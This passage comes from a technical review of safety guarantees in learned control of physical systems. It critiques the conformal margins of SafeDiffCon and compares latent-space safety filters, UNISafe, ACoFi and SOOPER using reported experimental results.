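If the new plan has the average weight, this equals SafeDiffCon's correction factor of $1+1/n$. A safe plan will usually have more than the average weight, because most Burgers recordings are unsafe and have lower weights. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 1, the others have almost none, and the new plan has a weight of 1. With $\alpha=0.05$, the margin should then cover 95.95% of the calibration weight, whereas SafeDiffCon's rule covers 95.10%. This difference is small, and replacing the unknown weight with the largest possible one would remove it. The omission would be serious with only a handful of calibration examples,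 or with weights concentrated on a few.

### Assumptions that the controller breaks

The next objections are harder to repair, because they concern what the controller does.

In the covariate-shift setting of Tibshirani and colleagues, the weights depend only on what is known before the outcome, which for a controller means the starting state, the target and the controls. SafeDiffCon's weights, $e^{-W(u,w)}$, also depend on the actual safety score, which is unknown for a new case. The general theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues allows such weights, but it requires trying every possible outcome of the new case and recomputing the weights for each, which SafeDiffCon does not do.

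The objection is much weaker in a deterministic system. The starting state and the controls determine the outcome, so a weight based on the outcome is indirectly a weight based on them. In a random system, the objection can be serious. In the earlier example of controls that lead to an unsafe outcome half the time, the unsafe outcomes get only 12% of the weight. If the prediction error is 0.02 for the safe outcomes and 0.30 for the unsafe ones, the margin at a target of 80% is 0.02, which is too small in half of all runs. Training changes how often the controller chooses these controls, but not how the physical system responds to them.

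The weights may also not match the controller actually used. They correct for one factor of $e^{-W}$, but ideal post-training alone produces plans with a density proportional to $p\,e^{-W}$. Guidance with the same penalty then adds at least part of a second factor, and fine-tuning shifts the plans again. With guidance at full strength, a calibration example with a penalty of 1 should have a weight of about 0.14 instead of 0.37. The margin could therefore be too small or too large, depending on whether the errors are bigger among the recordings that should have more weight.

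Theorem 4.1 also assumes that new plans are independent of the calibration data. In SafeDiffCon, however, $Q$ comes from those data and shapes the plans, and the algorithm reuses the same data in every round. In ordinary machine learning, testing on data that influenced training can greatly overstate a model's performance. Here, the calibration data influence the model only through one number per round, so the model can hardly memorise them. The effect is probably small, but the theorem does not cover it.

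An engineer could avoid the last two problems by doing a final calibration on complete runs of the finished controller, as described earlier. If the reported 2.4 minutes is the time for a single Burgers task, planning for 1,000 fresh tasks would take about 40 hours on one machine. This is practical for a simulated fluid, but it requires the new runs that SafeDiffCon otherwise avoids.

### The approximation of the weights

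Hu and colleagues offer Theorem 4.3 to justify leaving the ratio $p_\theta/p$ out of the weights. According to the theorem, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)$ is at most $\epsilon$, the exact and approximate weights give the same quantile with probability at least $1-C\sqrt\epsilon$.

Strictly speaking, the condition fails for a deterministic system such as Burgers. The starting state and the controls determine the rest of the trajectory, so all possible recordings lie on a thin surface in the space of states and controls. A model that samples states will almost always miss that surface slightly, which makes the divergence infinite even when the samples look good.

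Even with some noise in the data, the proof has a gap. It bounds the size of the region where the two densities differ by more than $\delta$, then treats this as the probability that a recording falls in that region. A large share of recordings can be concentrated in a small region. One can repair this by bounding the relative difference instead. For a recording drawn from $p$,

$$P\left(\left|\frac{p_\theta}{p}-1\right|>\delta\right)\le\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{\delta}.$$

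The repaired bound guarantees with 95% probability that all 1,000 calibration weights are within 1% of their correct values only if the divergence is about $10^{-13}$ or smaller. Even keeping the average error in the summed weights to at most one percentage point requires a divergence of about 0.00005 or smaller when the approximate weights are equal. The paper doesn't estimate the actual divergence.

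Another difficulty is that the constant $C$ depends on the particular calibration set and can be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof requires $\delta$ to be small enough that the quantile does not move. The closer the summed weights come to $1-\alpha$, the smaller $\delta$ must be, and a smaller $\delta$ weakens the probability bound by making $C$ larger.

### The margin as a working rule

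A good defence of the margin $Q$ is that it works in the experiments even where the theorem does not strictly apply. Removing it caused failures in three different systems, and it grows when the model's errors on recorded cases grow, as a margin should. SafeDiffCon describes its approach as "inspired by" conformal prediction, and engineers use many safety factors that nobody has derived from first principles.

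This reply is a convincing defence of the method, but it doesn't justify the probability attached to it. In their slides, Hu and colleagues call the interval a "guaranteed safety interval", and an operator who sets $\alpha$ to 1% will expect about one miss in a hundred. The experiments show only that, with these settings, the controllers had no failures in about 50 simulated runs per task.

### A later test on the same Burgers data

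*HardFlow* (2025) takes its Burgers recordings and its measures of unsafe behaviour from Hu and colleagues, but sets its own time-varying limits on the flow. At each sampling step of a flow-matching model, the method estimates the finished plan, finds a nearby plan that satisfies all the constraints and has a low objective value, and steers the sample towards it. The constraints include the discretised Burgers equation, with the viscosity allowed to vary within a known range, so the predicted states must approximately match those the controls would produce.

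The researchers then ran the controls through a finer simulation in 50 trials. The unconstrained model broke the limits in every trial, and a version with penalty guidance broke them in 36%. *HardFlow* and four methods that project the plan onto the constraints never broke them. As with SafeDiffCon, zero violations in 50 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%.

None of these five methods uses a calibrated margin. When the governing equation is known, imposing it on the plan appears to be another way to keep the gap small. SafeDiffCon needs only recordings, so it can be used on a system like the tokamak, where the experiments had no such equation to impose. The main comparison in *HardFlow* leaves out SafeDiffCon because that comparison covers only methods that do not change the model's parameters. The two papers' limits and objectives also differ too much for their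 results to be compared directly.

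## Safety scores computed from images

A controller that receives only camera images has to estimate its safety score from a latent, a compressed representation of each image computed by an encoder network. In the Burgers task, a fixed formula computes the safety score from the flow, but the numbers in a latent have no fixed physical meaning, so a second network usually has to learn the score from labelled examples. The predicted score can then be wrong for three reasons: the model predicts the wrong latent, the second network scores the latent incorrectly, or the latent has lost information that safety depends on.

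These errors add up to the gap. Let $s$ be the actual score of a future state, $z$ the latent of the image that the camera will really record there, and $\hat z$ the latent that the model forecasts. Let $h$ be the scoring network and $m(z)$ the average actual score of all situations that share the latent $z$. Then

$$s-h(\hat z)=\underbrace{s-m(z)}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{m(z)-h(z)}_{\text{scoring error}}+\underbrace{h(z)-h(\hat z)}_{\text{forecast error}}.$$

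Suppose the actual score is 0.80, situations with this latent average 0.65, and the scoring network outputs 0.62 for the real latent and 0.55 for the forecast one. The gap of 0.25 then consists of 0.15 from lost information, 0.03 from scoring and 0.07 from forecasting. More training data can reduce the scoring and forecast errors. Lost information remains until the designer changes the encoder, or adds a sensor if the camera never recorded the fact. (Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, similarly separate missing information from restricted decision rules and poor fitting, for controllers of language models.)

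### Predicting the chance of staying safe

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, predict from recent images whether a system will be safe $k$ steps later under a controller they cannot change. Their two simulated systems are a racing car, which is safe while it is on the track, and a pole balanced on a cart, which is safe while it leans by at most 6 degrees. The prediction concerns only the state at step $k$, so a car that leaves the track and returns by then counts as safe.

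Their main pipeline has four steps.

1. An encoder compresses each recent image into a latent.
2. A forecasting network predicts the latent $k$ steps ahead.
3. A decoder turns the predicted latent back into an image.
4. A classifier judges whether that image shows a safe state, and its output serves as a chance of safety.

The training loss also penalizes the encoder when the classifier misclassifies a reconstructed image, which makes the encoder more likely to keep details that matter for safety. As an alternative to the pipeline, Mao and colleagues train direct predictors, which go from past images to a safety verdict without an intermediate forecast. A direct predictor must be retrained for each horizon.

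Classifiers are often overconfident, so an output of 0.95 need not mean that 95% of such cases are safe. Mao and colleagues first rescale the outputs to match the frequencies in held-out data. They then sort further held-out cases into groups of equal size by predicted chance, and draw $M$ random samples of $N$ cases from each group, with replacement. For each sample they compute the difference between the average predicted chance $\bar q$ and the share of cases $\bar p$ that were really safe. The conformal rank, applied to these $M$ differences, gives a bound $c$ with

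$$P(|\bar q-\bar p|\le c)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for another sample from the same group. If the average prediction is 0.90 and $c$ is 0.03, the share of safe cases in the new sample lies between 0.87 and 0.93 with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

This is weaker than a bound on the chance of safety for a single image. In a group with an average of 0.90, half the cases could have a true chance of 1.00 and the other half 0.80. The samples also all come from the same recordings, so the theorem covers another draw from those recordings but not a new drive. On separate test data, the bounds met their 95% target, covering the error 97.7% of the time for the car and 95.9% for the pole.

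The conference version of *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) appears to have a mistake in the rank. It gives $\lceil (M/2+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the online version has $M+1$ in place of $M/2+1$. With $M=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the conference formula selects the 476th smallest difference instead of the 951st, and the resulting bound would cover a new sample only about 48% of the time. The same mistake may explain why the conference version reports a much smaller average bound for the racing car, 0.022 instead of 0.092.

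### How the errors grow with the horizon

For the racing car, the average bound of one forecasting pipeline rose from 0.03 at 20 steps to 0.22 at 60 and 0.41 at 200. At 200 steps, a predicted chance of 0.60 is compatible with an actual chance anywhere from 0.19 to 1. The average bound of a direct predictor that also works on latents never exceeded 0.025. The pipeline's measured calibration error at 200 steps averaged only 0.001, so it is unclear how much of the wide bound reflects real error.

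A predictor can have a small calibration error and still be unable to distinguish safe futures from unsafe ones. If 70% of futures are safe, a predictor that always outputs 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but useless as a check. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) therefore also reports how often a predictor labels an unsafe future safe. The paper adds a small physical car that has to stay in its lane, and a stronger pipeline that combines a transformer with latents built from a fixed set of codes. The table gives the share of unsafe futures that each predictor labeled safe.

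| System and horizons (in steps) | Predictor | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (60, 120, 180) | Direct | 27% | 39% | 54% |
| | Forecasting | 18% | 27% | 36% |
| Pole on a cart (10, 20, 30) | Direct | 8% | 28% | 34% |
| | Forecasting | 4% | 25% | 28% |
| Physical car (30, 60, 90) | Direct | 26% | 37% | 43% |
| | Forecasting | 32% | 35% | 42% |

Even the better predictor misses more than a quarter of the unsafe futures at the longest horizon. These rates come from labeling each future either safe or unsafe. An operator could catch more unsafe futures by requiring a higher predicted chance of safety, but this would also cause more false alarms.

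The 2023 and 2024 papers found that forecasting pipelines get worse faster than direct predictors as the horizon grows, but the 2025 paper concludes the opposite. This reversal seems to depend on the 2025 paper's stronger forecaster. On the racing car, the 2025 pipeline with the older type of forecasting network still had a lower F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) than its direct counterpart at all three horizons.

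The same paper isolates one way that forecast errors cause scoring errors. Forecast images come out blurred or with distorted colours, but the classifier was trained on real ones. It classified 0.4% of unsafe states as safe on real images of the racing car, compared with 53% on 500 strongly distorted forecasts that people had labelled by hand. A classifier that took the latent as input, without the decoder, still misclassified 31%.

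Mao and colleagues reduced the error to 7% by adapting the image classifier to each new image. They make several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjust the classifier so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more certain. This needs no new labels, but it optimizes the classifier's confidence rather than its correctness. For the pole, the error fell only from 22% to 17%.

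Calibration was also harder on the physical car. At 60 steps, rescaling cut one direct predictor's calibration error from 0.21 to 0.20 on the physical car, but from 0.12 to 0.005 for the same type of predictor on the simulated racing car. All these methods assume that images contain enough information to determine whether a state is safe. Mao and colleagues give the counterexample of an aircraft whose safety depends on stresses inside its components, which cameras cannot detect.

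### Hazards that the camera does not show

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) study such hazards in safety filters that work on latents. A safety filter checks a proposed action at run time and either accepts it or replaces it with one from a backup policy. In these filters, both the check and the backup policy learn from experience supplied by a world model, a network that predicts the next latent from the current one and an action.

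In their simplest test, a simulated vehicle may cross a hot plate but must not overheat. An infrared camera shows its temperature at all times, while an ordinary camera shows damage only after the vehicle has left the plate. The vehicle started at rest on the plate, still cool. With both cameras, the learned backup policy accelerated the vehicle off the plate in time, but with the ordinary camera alone, it kept the vehicle there until the vehicle overheated. In the world model that used only the ordinary camera, failure appeared only outside the plate, so staying put looked like the safest choice.

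This is the selection effect from earlier in a severe form, because the latent hid the danger in an entire region.

To measure what an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$, Kim and colleagues estimate their mutual information $I(Y;X)$, the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the uncertainty $H(Y)$ about the label. They train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and use

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\text{cross-entropy of the classifier}}{H(Y)}.$$

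A value of 0 means the observation gives no information about safety, and 1 means it fully determines whether the state is safe. For the vehicle, the estimate was 0.18 with the ordinary camera and 0.90 with both. The difference looks smaller in terms of accuracy, because the classifier was right 86% of the time with the ordinary camera and 98% with both. In a related test on the same task, about 73% of the states were safe, so always answering "safe" would achieve most of that 86%. Because the formula gives a lower bound, a low value can also mean that the simple classifier missed information in the observation.

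Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap. In an estimation gap, the latent does not determine whether the current state is safe, as with the hidden temperature. In a prediction gap, the model detects a failure once it has happened but cannot predict it. They produced a prediction gap with a robot that tilts an opaque bottle. The camera shows rice on the table after a spill, but it does not show whether the bottle is full before the robot tilts it.

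### Extra sensors during training

A robot may not need an extra sensor during operation if its world model was trained on that sensor's data. Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. They trained one world model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone, so the robot ran without the infrared camera.

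| World model | Pan lifted (20 trials) | Heat reading when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Ordinary camera, infrared as training target | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Both cameras in training and use | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The reading is the brightness of the wax in the infrared image, and 0.75 counts as overheating. With the infrared target, the robot learned to lift the pan but still could not judge when. It intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the robot with both cameras. That fits the mutual information, which stayed low (0.15) because the target adds nothing to the input. The target does teach the model how actions affect temperature. The model's forecasts of whether an action sequence would end safely reached an F1 score of 0.94, close to the 0.99 of the model with both cameras.

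For the rice-pouring task, Kim and colleagues calibrated the filter without changing the world model. A diffusion model proposed a pouring motion, and the world model predicted the probability that it would cause a spill. They used 50 recorded spills to set a conformal threshold intended to let through at most 12% of spill-causing motions. The threshold was a predicted probability of 0.02 for the camera-only model. It was 0.24 for a model that also used a touch sensor, because that model gave real spills higher probabilities.

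In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the robot pour 14% of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the motions and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration had made the two filters equally strict about spills, but the camera-only filter, which had less information, achieved this by also refusing most of the harmless motions.

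### When a safe and an unsafe state share a latent

A filter on a latent computes its decision from the latent and the proposed action, so it makes the same decision about an action in any two states that share a latent. If the action is safe in one state and hazardous in the other, every such filter is wrong about one of them. A better classifier cannot correct this error, but a second encoder can if the images contain the missing information. No encoder can distinguish two states that produce identical images.

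Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this conservatism from recorded transitions. Each transition has a latent, an action and a label for whether the action led to a hazard. They group similar latents and similar actions into cells because, in practice, no two recorded latents are exactly equal. The overlap $D_0$ is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

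The overlap is the least share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse if it accepts no recorded hazard. To prove this, let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell with $b_j\ge1$, and with it all the safe transitions there. The share it refuses is therefore at least

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

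A filter that refuses exactly these cells accepts no hazard and refuses exactly this share, so no larger bound is possible.

Take an invented data set with four cells.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

The filter must refuse cells B, C and D, which contain 50 of the 90 safe transitions, so the overlap is 56%. If it may accept one of the 20 hazards, it can accept cell B and refuse only 22% of the safe transitions. A single hazard can therefore change the overlap substantially, and safe transitions mislabelled as hazards would inflate it. Splitting cells can lower the overlap but never raise it, and with one transition per cell it would be zero for any latent, so comparing latents requires similarly fine cells.

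### What calibration can and cannot repair

A real filter usually reads the latent itself and gives each action a danger score, with no cells involved. The conformal threshold, computed here from the scores of recorded hazards alone, ensures that

$$P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{hazard})\le\alpha .$$

Like other conformal margins, the bound requires exchangeability, in this case between new and recorded hazards. If that condition is met, the bound holds for any latent and any classifier, however poor.

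The filter's guarantee does not cover safe actions. If a latent contains no information about safety, safe and hazardous actions have the same distribution of scores, so a threshold that accepts 2% of the hazardous actions also accepts only 2% of the safe ones. The filter then meets its guarantee but rejects the other 98% of safe actions, which makes the controller useless.

### Three ways to train the encoder

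Mootz and colleagues compared three existing designs on one task. A planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The encoders receive the ball's position and speed as numbers, but only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

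The first filter design trains a classifier on the latent of an already trained world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training, so the planner and filter share a latent. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for the filter on the safety labels only. Mootz and colleagues computed the overlap with 100 groups of latents and 9 groups of actions, and calibrated all three filters at $\alpha=0.02$.

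| Latent | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters accept about 2% of the hazards, as intended. The filter with the separate encoder refuses about half as many safe actions. The separate encoder also had the lowest overlap when the researchers halved or doubled the number of latent groups, although the order of the other two designs changed.

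The column on block hazards shows another effect of lost information. The bound is an average over all hazards, and most of them evidently involve walls, which a filter can avoid given the ball's position. A filter with no information about the block can therefore meet the 2% level while accepting 15% of the hazards the block causes.

A more direct test used 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, so that the same action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model's latent refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair. The images did contain the block, so the encoder had discarded it. With the labels added to the world model's training, its filter judged both scenes correctly in 10% of the pairs, while the separate encoder's filter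 did so in 86%.

Some refusals come from scoring errors rather than lost information. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same type of classifier the true positions of the ball and the block, it refused 25.9% of the safe actions, more than with the separate encoder, even though it had all the relevant information. The separate encoder had apparently learned features that made it easier for a small classifier to judge safety. The weak result for joint training is provisional because it comes from a single training run with one weight on the safety labels.

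At stricter levels, a poor latent causes the filter to refuse more safe actions. At $\alpha=0.002$, the filters on the two world-model latents refused 67% and 64% of the safe actions, compared with 28% for the filter using the separate encoder. At $\alpha=0.2$, all three refused about 4%.

Finally, Mootz and colleagues ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The shares of goals reached and of runs in which the filter permanently stopped the ball are based only on the 109 episodes with a reachable goal.

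| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The separate encoder let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter and removed most of the wall contacts. It still allowed more contacts than the other two designs, whose filters often kept the ball from going anywhere. The comparison is imperfect because the separate encoder used a different classifier in these runs, which rejects 19.4% of safe actions instead of 16.1%.

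The 2% level does not strictly apply to these runs because the hazards used for calibration came from random actions, not the planner's. Mootz and colleagues leave an extension to planned actions for future work, along with tests on other world models and physical robots.

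## Run-time checks with a backup policy

In the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues, an action counted as hazardous if the ball hit something during the pushes or while braking afterwards. A safety filter applies the same idea by accepting an action only if the system could still get to safety after it. A margin on a finished plan has to cover the model's errors over the whole plan, while a filter needs accurate predictions only for the next action and the recovery from it, and it repeats the check after each new measurement. If the model has misjudged a later part of the plan, the filter may still stop the system before it gets there.

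### Why recoverability keeps a system safe

A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, keeps the system within the safety limit from then on. The simplest filter repeats three steps.

1. It predicts the state $f(x,a)$ that follows if the controller's proposed action $a$ is executed in the current state $x$.
2. It simulates the backup policy from that predicted state.
3. If the whole simulated path is within the limit, the system executes $a$. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action.

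If the current state is recoverable and the predictions are exact, the system never breaks the limit, however bad the proposed actions are. The filter accepts an action only after checking that it leads to a recoverable state. If the filter rejects the action, the backup policy continues along a path that was already safe, so the next state is also recoverable. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

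A car driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. Every half second, the filter checks whether the car could drive on until the next check and still have room to stop. At 16 metres from the wall, driving on would leave 11 metres, so the filter allows it. At 11 metres, driving on would leave only 6, so the filter rejects it and the car brakes, stopping one metre from the wall.

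If the car starts 8 metres from the wall, it crashes whatever the filter does. The argument therefore holds only if the car starts in a recoverable state and the backup works. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 17 metres to stop, so braking 16 metres from the wall is already too late.

The filter also depends on accurate predictions. If the wall is 2 metres closer than the model predicts, the filter accepts the first action because it calculates that 11 metres remain, when only 9 do. This is the same gap between predicted and actual safety scores, here for a short path that ends in braking. A filter with a learned model therefore needs a margin too, and the four methods below set it in different ways.

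### Disagreement among models as a failure

In learned filters like those in the hot-plate experiment, each latent $z$ has a danger $\sigma(z)$, with zero as the limit, and the filter learns the value

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\sigma(z)+\gamma\max\left\{\sigma(z),\ \min_a V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. With $\gamma=1$ this is the earlier equation for the lowest danger that any controller could achieve. The backup policy picks the action with the lowest $V(z')$, and the filter overrides any proposed action whose $V(z')$ comes too close to zero.

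All of this learning uses futures predicted by the world model, and these predictions can be wrong where safety depends on them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car whose training data contain no examples of it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicts the car driving into that region, the car jumps to a safe place in the next predicted frame, so a filter trained on such predictions learns that the region is harmless.

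Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures in their own right.

1. After training the world model, Seo and colleagues train $K$ further networks on the same data. Network $k$ predicts a normal distribution $p_k$ for the next latent.
2. They measure how much the networks disagree about a latent and an action:

$$u=H\left(\frac1K\sum_{k}p_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\log\int p^2 .$$

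3. A conformal threshold $\epsilon$ separates normal disagreement from excessive disagreement.
4. The danger of a latent becomes $\max\{\sigma(z),\ \kappa(u-\epsilon)\}$, with $\kappa$ a positive constant, and the filter learns $V$ from this combined danger.

The subtraction in step 2 removes ordinary randomness from $u$. If two networks predict the same broad distribution, $u$ is zero even though the outcome is noisy. If they predict equally narrow distributions that do not overlap, $u$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Because $V$ covers future steps, the backup policy also avoids states that lead to excessive disagreement later.

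Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by computing a high quantile of $u$ within each held-out trajectory and then taking the conformal rank across trajectories. The filter will then, with a chosen probability, flag at most a chosen share of the transitions in a new trajectory from the same source as the training data. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards, since an infinite threshold would satisfy it and detect nothing.

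The threshold still worked well on a simulated car whose true safe region was known. The learned filter correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced its accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased that accuracy to 96% but reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%.

A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starts.

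| Filter | Block removed safely | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement $u$ | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With plain variance of the predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Plain variance had a slightly lower failure rate than the version with $u$, which the paper credits with the lowest, but the difference is within the range of chance. The advantage of $u$ is that it far less often stopped the robot from finishing. That version still failed in one run out of five, and it replaced five times as many actions as the filter based only on recorded failures.

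Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing the block game Jenga. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it with UNISafe than with the older filter. They claim a statistical guarantee only for detecting unfamiliar transitions, not for the safety of the whole system. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. Networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate.

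### A margin that follows recent errors

UNISafe fixes its threshold before the robot starts. If the floor turns out to be slippery, the threshold stays the same. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, instead changes the margin during operation. At each step $t$ it computes a conformal margin from the errors observed so far, at a working miscoverage level $\alpha_t$. It then checks whether the new error exceeded that margin and updates the level:

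$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate of misses, $\lambda$ is a step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, a miss lowers the level by 0.04, which widens the next margin. A success raises it by 0.01, so four successes cancel one miss.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

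When the level is below zero, the margin is infinite and a miss is impossible, so the level never falls below $-\lambda$. The share of misses therefore exceeds $\alpha$ by at most $(\alpha_1+\lambda)/(\lambda T)$. Starting from $\alpha_1=0.2$, the bound allows misses on up to 25% of the first 100 steps and 20.5% of the first 1,000. The proof uses only arithmetic, so the bound holds however the errors arise, even if they are not exchangeable.

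For the same reason, it guarantees little about any particular step. A rule that ignored the data could meet a 20% target by using an infinite margin four times in a row and a uselessly small one the fifth time. The real rule reacts to errors, but only after they happen. A single miss can be enough for a car to hit a wall, and starting from a level of 0.2, the rule can miss five times in a row before the margin becomes infinite.

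*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduces Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), which applies the rule to the kind of learned filter that UNISafe extends.

1. A network predicts the danger that would follow from the task policy's action.
2. The filter adds the current margin. If the sum is within the limit, less a small fixed allowance, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the learned backup policy acts.
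3. After the next camera image, the filter recomputes the danger from the new latent. The error is the amount by which the first prediction was too low, or zero if it was too high.
4. The error joins the record, and the update rule sets the next level and margin.

The "true" value in step 3 is the same network's estimate one step later. If the camera cannot show a hazard, such as the heat of the vehicle on the hot plate, both estimates can be equally wrong. The filter then records no error, and the margin may shrink. The theorem therefore bounds how often the network's later estimate exceeds its earlier upper bound, not how often the robot has an accident. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and do not claim that the backup policy is safe.

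The ACoFi tests used a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. "Over the limit" again refers to the learned danger value, not to collisions.

| Policy | Steps over the limit | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Filter with fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
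| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.5$ | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.1$ | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi used the backup about as often as the fixed threshold did, so its lower count comes mainly from using the backup at better times. Both filters made the car nearly useless at its task. The theoretical limit was also far above the actual result, since $\alpha=0.5$ would have permitted about 500 misses.

On a simpler simulated car, the adaptive margin reduced the number of steps over the limit from 1.2 to 0 per run of about 600 steps under normal conditions. With random disturbances to both speed and steering, it reduced the number from 3.4 to 2.4. ACoFi also used the backup more, about twice as often under normal conditions, but every run still reached all its goals.

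The theorem counts misses among all steps, so, as with the refused plans discussed earlier, it does not support the paper's further conclusion that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the task policy's own steps will be within the limit. With $\alpha=0.1$, the task policy acted in about 537 of the 1,000 steps. If all 100 permitted misses fell among those, its miss rate would be 19%.

### Falling back on a known policy

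The backup policies of UNISafe and ACoFi come from the same learned model as the check, so an error in that model can make both fail. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a backup that the engineer already has reason to trust. This prior policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data, is cautious and performs poorly. The aim is to learn a better policy on the real system without breaking the safety limit while learning.

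In the SOOPER algorithm, safety means keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a budget $d$, with later costs discounted by a factor $\gamma$.

1. A learned model predicts the next state and reports its own uncertainty, in practice the spread among several networks.
2. From this model the algorithm estimates $Q(x,a)$, the cost of taking action $a$ and then following the prior policy. It adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step, so that the estimate is an upper bound.
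3. At step $t$ of a real episode, the new policy's action goes ahead only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i}_{\text{cost so far}}+\gamma^t Q(x_t,a_t)<d .$$

4. If the test fails, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.
5. After the episode, the model and the new policy learn from the new data.

If the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and there is no discounting, an action with an estimated cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 2 passes the check because the total is 9. In a less familiar place, where the penalty is 4, the same action fails because the total is 11.

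The safety proof works like the argument about recoverable states. It assumes that the prior policy, followed from the start, stays within the budget. If a test passes, the controller can take one more action and then hand over to the prior policy without exceeding the budget in expectation. If a test fails, the controller hands over immediately, which the previous test already showed to be safe. The proof depends on both premises. Without a prior policy that is safe from the starting state, the first step fails, and if that policy uses more of the budget than estimated, no handover is guaranteed to be safe.

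Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget throughout learning. The actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, then, ignoring discounting, each episode can have a 10% chance of a crash and still meet the guarantee. The proof also requires that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty and are smooth with known bounds, and that the noise is Gaussian.

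SOOPER is designed to make refusals rarer. When an action fails the test in an episode simulated by the model, the episode ends, and the new policy receives as reward a low estimate of what the prior policy would have collected from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid handing over to the prior policy wherever it can collect more reward by itself. It also receives extra reward for visiting uncertain states. Data from those visits reduces the uncertainty penalty, so more actions pass the test. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward from the best safe policy tends to zero as the number of episodes grows.

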